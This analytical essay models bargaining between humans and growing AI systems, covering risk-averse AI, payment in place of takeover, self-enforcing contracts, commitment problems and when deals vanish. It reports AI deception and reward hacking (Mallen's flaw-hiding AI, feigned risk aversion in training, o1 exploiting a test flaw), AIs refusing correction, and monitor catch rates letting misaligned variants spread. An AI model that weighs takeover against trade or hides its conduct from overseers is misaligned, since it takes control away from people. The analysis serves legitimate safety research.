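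It is hard to tell from such results what an AI would accept instead of a takeover, because patterns that fit the same result at $10 million can imply very different prices. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion that valued the $20 million gamble at $8.5 million would accept about $130 million in the 51 percent example, which humans could afford. If the discount instead kept rising by 10 percentage points for each millionfold increase in the stakes, it would be only 45 percent at an average payoff of $10²⁵. The AI would then want more than a quarter of the prize, which is far more than humans could pay.

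Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train the target preference into four open models. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, and trained each model to respond as it would if it had the description in front of it. In one test question, the AI has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing everything
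- a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22 percent chance of losing everything

The average gain from the second gamble is more than 40 times as large, but the target AI chooses the first because it is less likely to lose its money.

The training made all four models more risk-averse, to different degrees. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original test. On two Gemma models, direct training worked at least as well. As side effects, all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model turned down gambles that the target AI would have taken.

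These results show that developers can change how models answer questions about risk, but not what a model would do if it could really take over. That is the most important case, and developers cannot safely test it. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but acknowledges that the gap between $100,000 and control of the world is enormous.

### Objections to relying on risk aversion

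An AI that already had hidden ambitions could pretend to be risk-averse during training. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple and may take hold before a model can scheme. In one experiment, GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from just 32 examples. Training also doesn't have to produce one exact disposition, since many different goals and degrees of risk aversion would lead an AI to accept a small payment. But this does not help if the AI is cautious about small sums and ambitious about large ones.

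A critic in *Risk averse AIs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that risk-averse AI systems might do nothing, or accept payments, until other AI systems took over. The critic adds that risk-neutral systems might make early takeover attempts that were very likely to fail but could warn humans of the danger. A defender in a parallel LessWrong discussion of the same name replies that each attempt might have more than a 1 percent chance of success. An attempt would also have to get quite far before it convinced governments, and by then its chance of success would probably be higher. Paying an AI to confess would avoid that risk, but a confession might persuade fewer people than a real attack.

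Humans want to pay misaligned AI systems for good safety research, but they may be unable to tell good research from bad. Forethought suggests paying later, when humans can judge the work. With a five-year delay, the $394 would rise to about $633. Even then, the deal works only if the AI expects that good work is more likely to earn the payment than bad work is to fool the judges or lead to a successful rebellion.

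If a small payment can buy an AI's loyalty, outsiders might buy it too, but not just by offering more. Such an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 from its developers to a 50 percent chance of the universe from someone else.

Threats could work better than bribes, because the utility function has no lower limit. If the AI cares about something that can fall below zero, a loss equivalent to $2,000 lowers its utility by about 485 million, while the best possible outcome raises it by 1. Such an AI would turn down unlimited wealth to avoid a one in 100 million chance of that loss. A hostile group that could credibly threaten it with such a loss would have great influence over it. Developers could promise extra pay to an AI that reported threats, and they can watch their own systems more closely than outsiders can. These measures might be enough against a weak group, but are less likely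 to be enough against a hostile government or a more capable AI.

Extreme aversion to losses could also make the AI disobey instructions that slightly increase the risk of disaster. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing human welfare. An AI with both might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

### Why a tiny price might go unpaid

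If AI systems cannot be made risk-averse in this way, they would need another reason to leave humans the resources they live on. Growth might make those resources a very small share of the total, but that does not give an AI a reason to give them up, even if the share is only the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

Having something the AI wants may not be enough for a deal either. Yudkowsky points out that a billionaire who would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from a cookie still won't pay $77 for it if a cheaper one is available elsewhere.

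According to Yudkowsky, an AI that wanted to keep humans alive would not need a whole solar system to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Human survival would therefore depend on what the AI wants rather than on how much energy is available.

The hope that an AI will leave Earth alone is more plausible if its goals are *satiable*, meaning that beyond some point, more resources do nothing for it. An AI that wanted only to solve a fixed list of equations might need a few data centers and have no use for the Sun. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect at least some AI systems to have insatiable goals:

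- A company whose AI escaped to the woods and lived quietly on one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another.
- Training an AI to solve harder problems also trains it to be more persistent.
- If a goal has a hundred parts and just one of them can always benefit from more energy, the AI will always want more energy.
- An AI content with little might still build a successor that is not.

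Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1 as evidence of persistence. The program that o1 had to break into failed to start, so o1 found another flaw in the test setup and used it to start the program and retrieve the secret. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence of insatiable goals, because a persistent AI could still stop once it had finished its task. The commercial argument is stronger. If many companies are building AI systems, even a few systems with insatiable goals could be enough to threaten Earth's sunlight.

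Forethought's risk-averse AI is not strictly satiable either, because more wealth always adds something to its utility. But once it has $2,000, the rest of the universe can add only about two billionths to that utility, so it would take the sunlight only if doing so carried almost no risk of losing what it had.

Even limited wants that would take little to satisfy can lead to conflict. Alex Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a hypothetical AI that wants things such as reward, approval and continued existence, and sometimes hides flaws in its work to get them. Developers catch and penalize some of this, but the AI learns from the penalties to hide its behavior better. Eventually the developers see no misbehavior, even though the AI's aims have not changed. Satisfying such wants early would remove some of the AI's reason to deceive its developers.

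Satiable goals limit how much an AI will ask for, but the AI may still care a great deal about how certain it is to get what it wants. If cooperating gives it a 95 percent chance of continuing to exist and taking over gives it a 97 percent chance, offering more money will not help. Humans would have to raise its chance of surviving if it cooperates.

### Care for humans instead of payment

An AI might also give humans resources because it cares how they fare. Humans would then not need to offer useful work or make a credible threat. But they could not bargain for this care, so developers would have to build it into the AI before humans lost their leverage.

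Mohseni calculates how much care would be enough. Let α (alpha) be the weight that the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), with the remaining weight on its own output. Consider a fully independent AI that produces κ if it keeps all the resources. If it gives humans a share x, its payoff is

(1 − α)κ(1 − x) + αu(x),

where u(x) is the human payoff. As in the earlier example, humans need 0.10 of the resources to reach their pre-AI baseline of 0.632. Giving them that share costs the AI 0.10κ of output. If the AI is to be at least as well off as it would be with everything, the weighted gain must cover the weighted loss:

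0.632α ≥ (1 − α) × 0.10κ.

Solving for α gives

α ≥ 0.10κ/(0.10κ + 0.632).

When κ is 10, α must be at least 1/1.632, or about 0.61. When κ is 1,000, it must be at least 100/100.632, or about 0.994. The gift is a tenth of the resources in both cases, but the more capable AI gives up 100 times as much output. Giving humans more than the baseline share would require at least as much care, because each extra unit of resources helps them less.

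This bound holds for any method of dividing the gains. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives humans only what it would freely choose to give. It stops when another unit for humans is worth no more to it than the output it loses. α must be higher for the AI to stop at the baseline share, as the following table shows.

| Capability (κ) | Least care under any bargaining method | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
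|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The individual numbers mean little, because they depend on the units used for human welfare and AI output. If the units made the human baseline 63.2 instead of 0.632, the bound for κ = 1,000 would fall from 0.994 to 0.61, with no change in how the AI behaved. But whatever the units, a hundredfold rise in capability in this example requires a hundredfold rise in the weight on human welfare relative to the AI's own output.

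The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources must grow without limit relative to that unit's value to humans at their baseline. If its goals were satiable, the output it lost by supporting humans would stop growing. For example, if giving up a tenth of its resources never reduced the AI's output by more than 2 units, an α of 2/2.632, or about 0.76, would always satisfy the bound.

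Growth could also keep the required care from rising. In the example, AI makes resources 10 times as productive in human hands. If that multiple rose to 1,000 along with κ, humans would need only 0.001 of the resources and the bound would stay at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this reasoning but doubts the trend could continue indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy. If their needs never fell below 0.02 of the resources, the bound for κ = 1,000 would be about 0.97.

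The same formula shows when it would matter that Earth's sunlight is such a tiny share of the AI's resources. Suppose that 4.5 parts in ten billion of those resources are enough to restore the human baseline. With κ at 1,000, the bound on α falls to less than one in a million, and it would reach one half only if κ were about 1.4 billion. An AI that didn't care about humans at all would still take the sunlight, but one that cared even a little might not. A vast supply of resources is therefore much more useful to humans if developers have achieved at least a small amount of alignment.

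The AI must also care about the right thing. Mohseni shows that if an AI cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, its effective alignment is lower than α suggests. For instance, an AI that valued people's reported satisfaction might find it easier to change the reports than to give people land. Humans may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, which is harder to provide than food and energy. An AI with modest goals could easily feed everyone and still refuse correction. Humans who value that ability need an AI that cares enough to accept correction, even if its goals are satiable.

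## Agreements that must hold over time

A deal that both sides accept can fail later if one of them would do better by breaking it. Courts enforce ordinary business contracts, but they could not hold an AI to an agreement if the AI were strong enough to ignore their rulings. Without an outside enforcer, an agreement lasts only if it is what economists call *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party always prefers keeping it to breaking it.

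A positive surplus today is not enough to make an agreement last. Suppose humans and an AI would each gain 10 from working together this year, but the AI could gain 30 by taking what the humans supply and giving nothing back. If doing so would end the relationship, the AI will cooperate only if the later years of cooperation are worth at least 20 to it today.

### Many small trades against one attack

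Salib and Goldstein argue that repeated trade could give humans and AI enough reason to keep the peace. Their model starts with a single sale. If buyer and seller both keep the bargain, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. A party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing, so without a court each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, so both keep the bargain.

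A court can enforce a sale but not a promise not to destroy the other side. Salib and Goldstein therefore compare a long series of sales with one attack. A party that attacks an unsuspecting partner gets a payoff of 5,000 and ends the game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Peaceful trade brings 3 per round, so its total passes 5,000 after 1,667 rounds.

This sum counts a gain in round 1,667 as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that they ignore discounting for simplicity, and that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only of very patient parties. With a discount factor d, trade that goes on forever is worth

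3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.999, even endless trade is worth just 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

| Discount factor per round | Value of endless trade | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | No number is enough |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
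| 1 | No limit | 1,667 |

This requirement is harder to meet when rounds are longer. If the parties trade every day, a daily discount factor of 0.9994 compounds to about 0.80 a year, and many investors would be patient enough to meet that. If they trade once a year, they would have to discount the future by less than 0.06 percent a year.

The discount factor also has to account for the risk that the relationship will end for some other reason. An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced after each round can expect about 1,000 rounds of trade, worth 3,000 in total, however patient it is. With daily trade, those rounds would take a little under three years, which is longer than companies have kept many models in service.

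The gains from trade may also shrink. With a discount factor of 0.9995, endless trade at 3 per round is worth 6,000, but only about 2,000 if the gain falls by 0.1 percent each round. Mohseni makes this objection to relying on legal rights for AI, arguing that they support trade only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trading with humans disappear as the AI stops needing humans.

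The model also has a problem with how it counts gains. In Salib and Goldstein's version, an attack at any point sets the attacker's total at 5,000, as if it wiped out everything the attacker had earned before. An AI that had earned 6,000 from 2,000 rounds of trade would therefore lower its total to 5,000 by attacking. In reality, it would probably keep most of what it had earned, so it would compare the attack only with future trade, and would have to do so again in every round.

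This matters most in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, which works through a three-round game. Each side gets 4 per round from cooperating, or 12 in all, but only 10 in total from a successful attack, so both cooperate to the end. If an attacker could keep its earlier gains, it would get 8 + 10 = 18 by attacking in the third round, and cooperation would fail. The argument for peace through trade therefore needs a future with no known last round, which Salib and Goldstein assume for the longer game.

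Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side must still trust the other not to strike first. If trade is worth 5,001, a party should attack once it thinks there is more than about a 0.1 percent chance that the other will. If trade is worth 6,000, it should attack only if it thinks that chance is above 50 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights while they are still weak, when humans could simply take the value of their work. Humans would have to give something up to do this, so it would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than an announcement.

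### How economists model self-enforcing contracts

Economists have studied the same problem in labor markets and in villages without formal insurance. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) considers a worker who dislikes risk and a firm that does not mind it. The market wage fluctuates, so the firm can offer a steadier wage as insurance. But the worker may leave when the market wage is high, and the firm may hire someone else when it is low.

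Patience decides how much insurance is possible. Suppose that every year one of two households, chosen by chance, harvests 15 and the other harvests 5. Each household's utility is the natural logarithm of what it eats, so both would like to share equally and have 10 every year. The lucky household has to give up 5, which costs it ln 15 − ln 10, or about 0.405 units of utility. In return, it can expect to be better off by about 0.144 units in each later year. If cheating would end the arrangement for good, the lucky household shares equally only if

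0.144 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 0.405,

so d must be at least 0.74. If d is between 0.50 and 0.74, the households can sustain smaller transfers. Below 0.50, they cannot sustain any.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, prove that critical values like these exist in a much more general model. Full insurance is possible above one value of the discount factor, and if there are no outside penalties for cheating, no insurance is possible below a second, lower value. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996) likewise finds that sufficiently patient people share risk fully in the long run, while less patient people never do.

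Nobody knows what discount factor an advanced AI would have, and training could change it. For example, Dhoot and colleagues found that training models to be risk-averse also made them less patient. An AI trained this way might accept a smaller payment but be harder to hold to a long agreement.

If full insurance is impossible, the best contract keeps its terms the same as long as both parties prefer to continue. If one of them would otherwise leave, the terms change in its favor by just enough to keep it. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, apply this rule when both parties' exit payoffs change over time, and add that the contract ends if no future terms would keep both.

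The evidence for these models is fairly good where people have tested them. Ligon and colleagues tested their model on household consumption data from three Indian villages. It predicted consumption better than a model in which villagers shared all their risks, and it fully explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income. It explained differences between households less well, since richer ones consumed less than it predicted. In their 2007 review, Thomas and Worrall find the strongest support for models of labor contracts in which workers can leave but firms keep their promises. That is encouraging for a deal that only one side can leave, but in all these cases both sides are people, and neither becomes a hundred times more capable during the contract.

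### When the AI's exit payoff rises every period

The same rule shows how a deal might change as an AI's prospects improved. Suppose the joint value is 100 per period, the humans' exit payoff is 10, and the AI's share starts at 50. The AI's exit payoff starts at 30 per period and rises by 15 each period, whether or not it stays in the deal. Suppose also that the AI prefers a steady share and that the two sides exchange work and payment at the same time.

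| Period | AI's exit payoff | AI's share | Humans' share | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 50 | Both prefer to stay |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | 50 | Both prefer to stay |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 40 | The AI gets just enough more to stay |
| 4 | 75 | 75 | 25 | The AI gets just enough more to stay |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 10 | Neither side gains by staying |
| 6 | 105 | – | – | The deal ends |

In period 3, the AI could get 60 by leaving, so its share rises from 50 to 60, just enough to keep it in the agreement. The humans make all the concessions until period 5, when they too get only their exit payoff and can concede no more. In period 6, the two exit payoffs add up to 115, which is more than there is to divide, so no split can keep both sides in the agreement.

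The outside option principle predicts the same shares, but the two theories differ if the AI's exit payoff later falls. Suppose that after period 4 a new defense permanently reduces that payoff from 75 to 45. If the parties bargained afresh, the AI's share would go back to 50. Under a self-enforcing contract it would stay at 75, because both sides would still prefer the deal to leaving. A temporary gain in the AI's power could therefore permanently worsen the terms for humans.

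A single bad period need not end a deal. Suppose the AI's exit payoff jumps to 95 for one period and then falls to 50 for good. Staying together produces 5 less than separating in the bad period, but 40 more in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 0.9 × 40/(1 − 0.9) = 360 today. If leaving is permanent, both sides can do better by staying, as long as the AI gets enough later to make up for what it gives up now. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) describe the same basic requirement for employment, which is that continuing must produce enough surplus over what the parties could jointly get if the contract ended. The deal in the table has no such later gains, because every period after the fifth is worse than the one before.

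### Whether a foreseen end comes early

In the table, both sides cooperate through period 5 even though they know the deal will end in period 6. They can do this because they complete each exchange at once, so neither has to trust the other to do its part later.

Now suppose that one side has to go first. In each round, an AI does research that costs it 4 and is worth 10 to humans, who pay it 7 afterward. Each side gains 3. If the humans refused to pay, they would save 7 but lose all later trade. Without a court, they therefore pay only if

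3d/(1 − d) ≥ 7,

so d must be at least 0.70.

If everyone knows that round 10 will be the last, the humans have no reason to pay in that round, so the AI won't do the work. Nothing the humans do in round 9 can then affect round 10, so they have no reason to pay in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so no trade takes place, even though each round would have produced a surplus of 6. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. If humans and an AI could both predict when the AI would stop needing people, agreements that relied on later reward might end long before then.

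An uncertain end does much less damage. If the parties do not otherwise discount the future, the trade survives as long as each round has at most a 30 percent chance of being the last. Ligon and colleagues make a similar point about villagers, who do not live forever. It is enough that they think the arrangement may continue, perhaps through their children, and that their discount factor reflects how likely this is.

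Outside penalties can also prevent the collapse, even when the last round is known. Suppose humans who failed to pay would lose 5 because, for example, other AI systems would stop dealing with them. They would then pay up to 5 in the last round. The AI's costs are only 4, so a price between 4 and 5 suits both sides. Because the humans can now expect a trade in round 10, they have something to lose in round 9, and the reasoning that ruled out trade in the earlier rounds no longer applies.

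The simplest remedy is to pay on delivery, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this severely limits which agreements are possible. It works for chips or electricity, but not for safety research whose quality humans can judge only years later, or for a promise to leave humans a share of future resources.

Immediate payment does not protect against an attack either. In the earlier game, an attack brings 5,000. If the attacker also keeps what it has already earned, each side would rather attack than trade for 3 in a known last round. Both would foresee this and want to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the first round.

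A rising exit payoff can have the opposite effect and make an AI wait. Suppose an AI can attempt a takeover only once. The attempt is worth 50 to it now and will be worth 60 next year, and its discount factor is 0.95. Waiting is then worth 57 today, so the AI will stay for the year even if humans offer it nothing. The same holds as long as the value of an attempt grows by more than about 5.3 percent a year. Once growth falls below that rate, the AI may suddenly demand much more or leave.

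If an AI is improving quickly, years of peaceful cooperation are weak evidence that a deal with it is working. Salib and Goldstein accept that their own proposal carries a related risk. If legal rights for AI only delayed a conflict, those rights could make the eventual conflict more harmful to humans.

### Promises from the side that is getting stronger

A stronger AI might want to promise not to use its strength to demand better terms. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, which is about states, explains that such a promise may fail even though both sides would like it to work, because the weaker side knows the promise will be worthless once the other side has become dominant.

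Powell finds that a shift in power prevents a deal when it is large and fast enough. The side that is strong today will accept only if it gets at least as much as it could secure by using its strength now. The rising side can provide only part of that immediately and must promise the rest. After such a shift, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise, so its rival won't accept the promise in the first place.

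For example, suppose humans and an AI produce 100 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, all their output from now on is worth 1,000. If humans forced a confrontation this year, they would secure 600 and the AI 300, and the conflict would destroy the other 100. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave humans 650 and the AI 350. But in a year the AI will be stronger, and humans will be able to secure only 400.

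This year, the AI can give humans at most the entire output of 100. After that, they can count on only 400, worth 360 today. The best offer they can believe is therefore worth 460, well short of 600. The AI has no credible way to share the surplus of 100.

The result changes if the same loss of power happens gradually. Suppose the amount that humans could secure falls by 40 a year for five years, from 600 to 400. In the first year, they need 600 − 0.9 × 560 = 96 to be willing to wait, and the AI can give them that out of the year's output. In the next four years they need only 92, 88, 84 and 80, so the deal holds even though humans end up just as weak.

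In general, if M is what the declining side could secure now and M′ is what it could secure one period later, a deal is possible only if M − dM′ is no more than the current period's output. The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argues that rational parties may be able to keep reaching deals as power shifts continuously. AI may not develop so smoothly. Average performance has improved predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems that improve themselves could speed up development. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast capabilities can increase, which in this example would keep each year's loss small enough for the AI to make up.

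### Making a promise before it is needed

Mohseni studies the same problem over two periods. In the first, the AI depends on humans, and the two sides agree on how to divide resources. Humans can then either keep things as they are or let the AI become more capable and independent. If they let it develop, the two sides bargain again in the second period, when the AI is in a stronger position.

One of Mohseni's examples shows how much the two sides can lose. In the first period, the AI's capability is 2. If it does not care about humans, bargaining gives humans a payoff of about 0.84 and the AI an output of about 0.76. In the second period, the AI's capability is 100. If it left humans a quarter of the resources, they would get about 0.92 and the AI would produce 75. Both would be better off than in the first period, and the AI would produce almost 100 times as much.

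But suppose the AI no longer needs humans in the second period. It can produce 100 alone, so it has no reason to give up a quarter of the resources, and no deal exists. Humans would be left with about 0.13. If they foresee this and can still stop the AI from developing, they will, and the AI will get 0.76 instead of 75.

Mohseni's Proposition 5 gives the general result that humans stop the AI when they expect the later agreement to give them less than the present one. They have more reason to stop an AI with more independence or bargaining power. If the AI can commit in the first period to a share for the second, humans stop it only when no later share would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

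A binding promise could therefore preserve a deal that the parties could not reach later. In the first period, the AI's alternative to leaving humans a quarter is being stopped, so it has good reason to agree, and the bargaining set is not empty. By the second period, the bargaining set is empty because the AI could keep everything instead.

In the example, humans stop an AI that doesn't care about them under 65 percent of the second-period conditions, leaving both sides worse off. This rises to 86 percent if the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8, because such an AI is so generous in the first period that humans have more to lose from a new bargain. The problem disappears only once the weight passes about 0.995. These percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose, but they suggest that moderate care can't replace a binding promise.

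### What could make the promise bind

A penalty could make the AI keep its promise if the AI would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the example, the AI gains 25 units of output by taking back the humans' quarter, so the penalty must exceed 25 units. Ligon and colleagues note that villagers who can store wealth may be able to post a bond, which they forfeit if they cheat. But an AI that can produce at most 2 units when it makes the promise cannot post a bond of more than 25.

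The bond would have to become more valuable as the AI became more capable. Control over chips that the AI will need later might work, provided the AI could not seize them or make its own. But this is nearly the same as requiring the AI to remain dependent on humans. If it stopped depending on them, the penalty would lose its force at the same time as their other leverage.

Mohseni raises two further difficulties. The arrangement has to bind an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it. The parties also bargain over the terms, so an AI that is already powerful when they write them will get terms that favor it. Both are reasons to set up the arrangement while humans can still refuse to go ahead.

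Something must also enforce the promise after humans no longer can. If other AI systems enforce it, humans depend on those systems caring about them or having their own reason to punish a breach. The alternative is a constraint inside the AI that makes it keep the promise even when it would gain by breaking it. Mohseni counts this as a form of alignment. It may be easier to achieve than general concern for human welfare, since the AI would only have to keep one agreement. But humans would need to verify the constraint before giving up their power to stop the AI, and the constraint would have to survive every later change the AI made to itself.

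## What decides when the last deal disappears

Humans have a limited time to secure a binding promise from an AI that will eventually stop needing them. How long they have depends on how fast the AI's exit payoff grows compared with the joint value.

### Two growth rates

Suppose humans and an AI produce a joint value of 100 a year by staying together. The AI could get 30 a year by leaving, and humans could get 20. The joint value grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, which multiplies it by about 1.35 every year. The humans' exit payoff stays at 20, and the AI's grows at a continuous rate g. After t years, the surplus is

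100e^(0.3t) − 30e^(gt) − 20.

The last deal disappears when this falls below zero. The following table gives the results for three values of g. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Growth of the AI's exit payoff | Largest surplus | When the surplus peaks | When the last deal disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 63 | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 45% a year | 145 | 5.3 years | 7.9 years |
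| 30% a year | No limit | Never | Never |

The surplus starts at 50 in all three cases and rises at first. When g is 60 percent, the AI's exit payoff initially grows by 18 a year (60 percent of 30), while the joint value grows by 30. The exit payoff then starts to grow faster than the joint value. The surplus peaks at about 63, falls back to 50 after 2.8 years, and is gone a year later. When g is 45 percent, the surplus nearly triples, and it peaks only 2.6 years before it disappears.

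Neither large gains from working together nor a rising human income therefore means that the last deal is far from disappearing. The next table shows the 60 percent case under the outside option principle, assuming both sides are equally patient. The AI gets half the joint value until it could get more by leaving.

| Year | Joint value | AI's exit payoff | Surplus | What humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
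| 0 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 135 | 55 | 60 | 67 |
| 2 | 182 | 100 | 63 | 83 |
| 3 | 246 | 181 | 44 | 64 |
| 3.8 | 312 | 292 | 0 | 20 |

Humans grow richer for the first 1.7 years. About two years after that, they get only their exit payoff.

A simple approximation shows what matters most. If the humans' exit payoff is small enough to ignore and the joint value grows at rate r, the last deal disappears after about

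ln(V/a)/(g − r)

years, where V and a are today's joint value and AI exit payoff. This gives 4.0 years at 60 percent and 8.0 years at 45 percent, close to the exact answers. Halving the gap between the two growth rates doubles the time. Halving the AI's exit payoff today adds less, about 2.3 years in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

The date would be hard to predict from early measurements. After one year, the AI's exit payoff would be about 55 if it grew at 60 percent a year and 47 if it grew at 45 percent. Someone who misjudged that payoff by 16 percent could be wrong by four years about when deals end. If the payoff grew at 31 percent, only slightly faster than the joint value, deals would remain possible for about 120 years.

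### What could change the rates

An automated supply chain for chips and power would raise the AI's exit payoff more than the joint value. If robots learned to repair power stations, an AI on its own would gain a power supply, while an AI that worked with humans would gain only any improvement over its existing human crews. Trade among AI systems would have a similar effect, because each could buy from the others what it now gets from people.

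A sudden jump in capability could end deals even if the AI's exit payoff and the joint value normally grew at the same rate. If both grow at 30 percent, an exit payoff that starts at 30 percent of the joint value stays at that share. A breakthrough that multiplied the exit payoff by more than about 3.3 without changing the joint value would make the exit payoff larger than the joint value, and no deal would be possible from then on. Deals would still be possible if the breakthrough multiplied both by the same factor.

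AI research is one possible source of such jumps. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, much depends on whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling of the number of AI researchers produces improvements that allow another doubling, until some other limit gets in the way.

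Growth rates would then rise over time. Suppose the growth rate of the AI's exit payoff starts at 45 percent and doubles every year, while the joint value keeps growing at 30 percent. The last deal then disappears after about 1.8 years instead of 7.9. This case is extreme, because better algorithms would also raise the joint value, and algorithms alone cannot build a power station or replace a worn-out chip.

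New tasks for humans would keep deals possible for longer. If they raised the growth rate of the joint value from 30 to 40 percent while the AI's exit payoff grew at 45 percent, deals would last about 24 years. But the AI would have to value these tasks and be unable to do them alone, or its exit payoff would grow faster too. Salib and Goldstein argue that worthwhile bargains may remain possible for much longer than many people expect, partly because humans may stay better than AI at some valuable activities even after AI has overtaken them at most others.

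AI could also relieve the scarcity that makes people expensive to support. In the maintenance example, an AI gains by hiring people only if n × u is less than 1, where n is the number of jobs it can do with one unit of compute and u is the compute that a person's upkeep displaces per job. With n at 100 and u at 0.005, the product is 0.5. If n grows at 45 percent a year and u stays constant, the trade ends after about 1.5 years. If cheaper energy and food also reduce u by 35 percent a year, the product grows at only 10 percent a year and the trade lasts 6.9 years. The trade would last as long as u fell at least as fast as n rose, but u could not keep falling that fast forever.

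### Mohseni's illustrative path

Mohseni follows an AI whose position improves in several ways at once along a path from 0 to 1. Points on the path do not correspond to calendar dates. The AI's capability rises from 1 to 1,000, its independence from 0.1 to 1, and its bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.15 to 1. The share of their pre-AI baseline that humans would lose if talks failed rises from 20 to 95 percent. Humans need a third of the resources to match that baseline and at least 5 percent to keep their work going.

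The following table shows what happens if the AI does not care about humans. Mohseni reports the first two positions, and the third follows from the same assumptions.

| Position on the path | AI's independence | AI's capability | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.34 | 6.5 | The deal that the two sides reach leaves humans below their baseline |
| 0.63 | 0.67 | 77 | No possible deal keeps humans at their baseline |
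| 0.94 | 0.95 | 680 | No deal exists |

Humans fall below their baseline while the AI still depends on them for about two thirds of its output. This happens early because Mohseni assumes that the AI's bargaining power rises fastest at the start. A slower rise would delay this first change but not the other two, which depend only on what the AI can do alone and what humans need.

For most of the path, from 0.27 to 0.94, humans and the AI can still make deals, but the deals they reach leave humans poorer than they were before AI. Just before the last deal disappears, humans get a payoff of about 0.14, or 22 percent of their baseline.

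### One agent and all agents

The last deal can disappear at a very different time for a single AI agent and its employer. Suppose the two produce 100 together. The agent could earn 90 by doing the same work for other customers, and the employer could get 20 by switching to a rival agent. Their exit payoffs total 110, more than the 100 they would have to split, so no deal keeps them together.

But the 90 the agent gets depends on other people for customers, chips and electricity. If every AI stopped working with every human at once, the same agent might get only 5. So when one agent's deal with its employer ends, it may mean no more than a worker changing jobs, and it could happen long before AI as a whole could do without people.

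The last deal could also disappear later, because people and other AI systems could easily stop a single agent that tried to leave with its employer's computers. Millions of agents that left together would be much harder to stop, so a group might gain by leaving even when no single agent could gain by leaving alone.

An agent today also lacks the legal standing to leave. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, signed the lease on a café in Stockholm before handing the café over to an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them, and that contracts between humans and AI are at best unenforceable. Whatever an agent earns today belongs to its owner. Giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts would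 make trade with them easier, but it would also raise each agent's payoff from leaving its current employer.

Treating all AI systems as one party also hides changes in the mix of systems. Mohseni considers variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants give humans a tenth of their resources and misaligned variants give nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take half of the resources of those they catch, the expected loss is 25 percent. This is more than the 10 percent that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 15 percent of them, the expected loss falls to 7.5 percent and the misaligned variants spread.

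When AI systems monitor one another, the result also depends on how many are already misaligned. If aligned monitors catch half of the offenders when nearly all systems are aligned, and proportionally fewer as alignment becomes rarer, the tipping point comes when 60 percent of systems are misaligned. Misaligned variants die out below that share and take over above it, where too few aligned monitors remain.

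In one of Mohseni's simulations, most variants start out caring a lot about humans. If the mix of variants never changes, the average human payoff falls below the baseline 75% of the way along the illustrative path. With slow selection this happens at 68%, and with fast selection at 29%. Developers could prevent this by retiring misaligned variants, if they could recognize them.

Humans would not all lose their deals at the same time. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control something the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. They stay above their baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if it does not care about them. For everyone else to stay above theirs when its independence is only 0.5, the AI must give human welfare a weight of 0.81. The gap comes from assuming that this larger group has less bargaining power and more to lose from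 a conflict. With the same bargaining power and losses as the 5 percent, they would not need the AI to care about them at an independence of 0.5.

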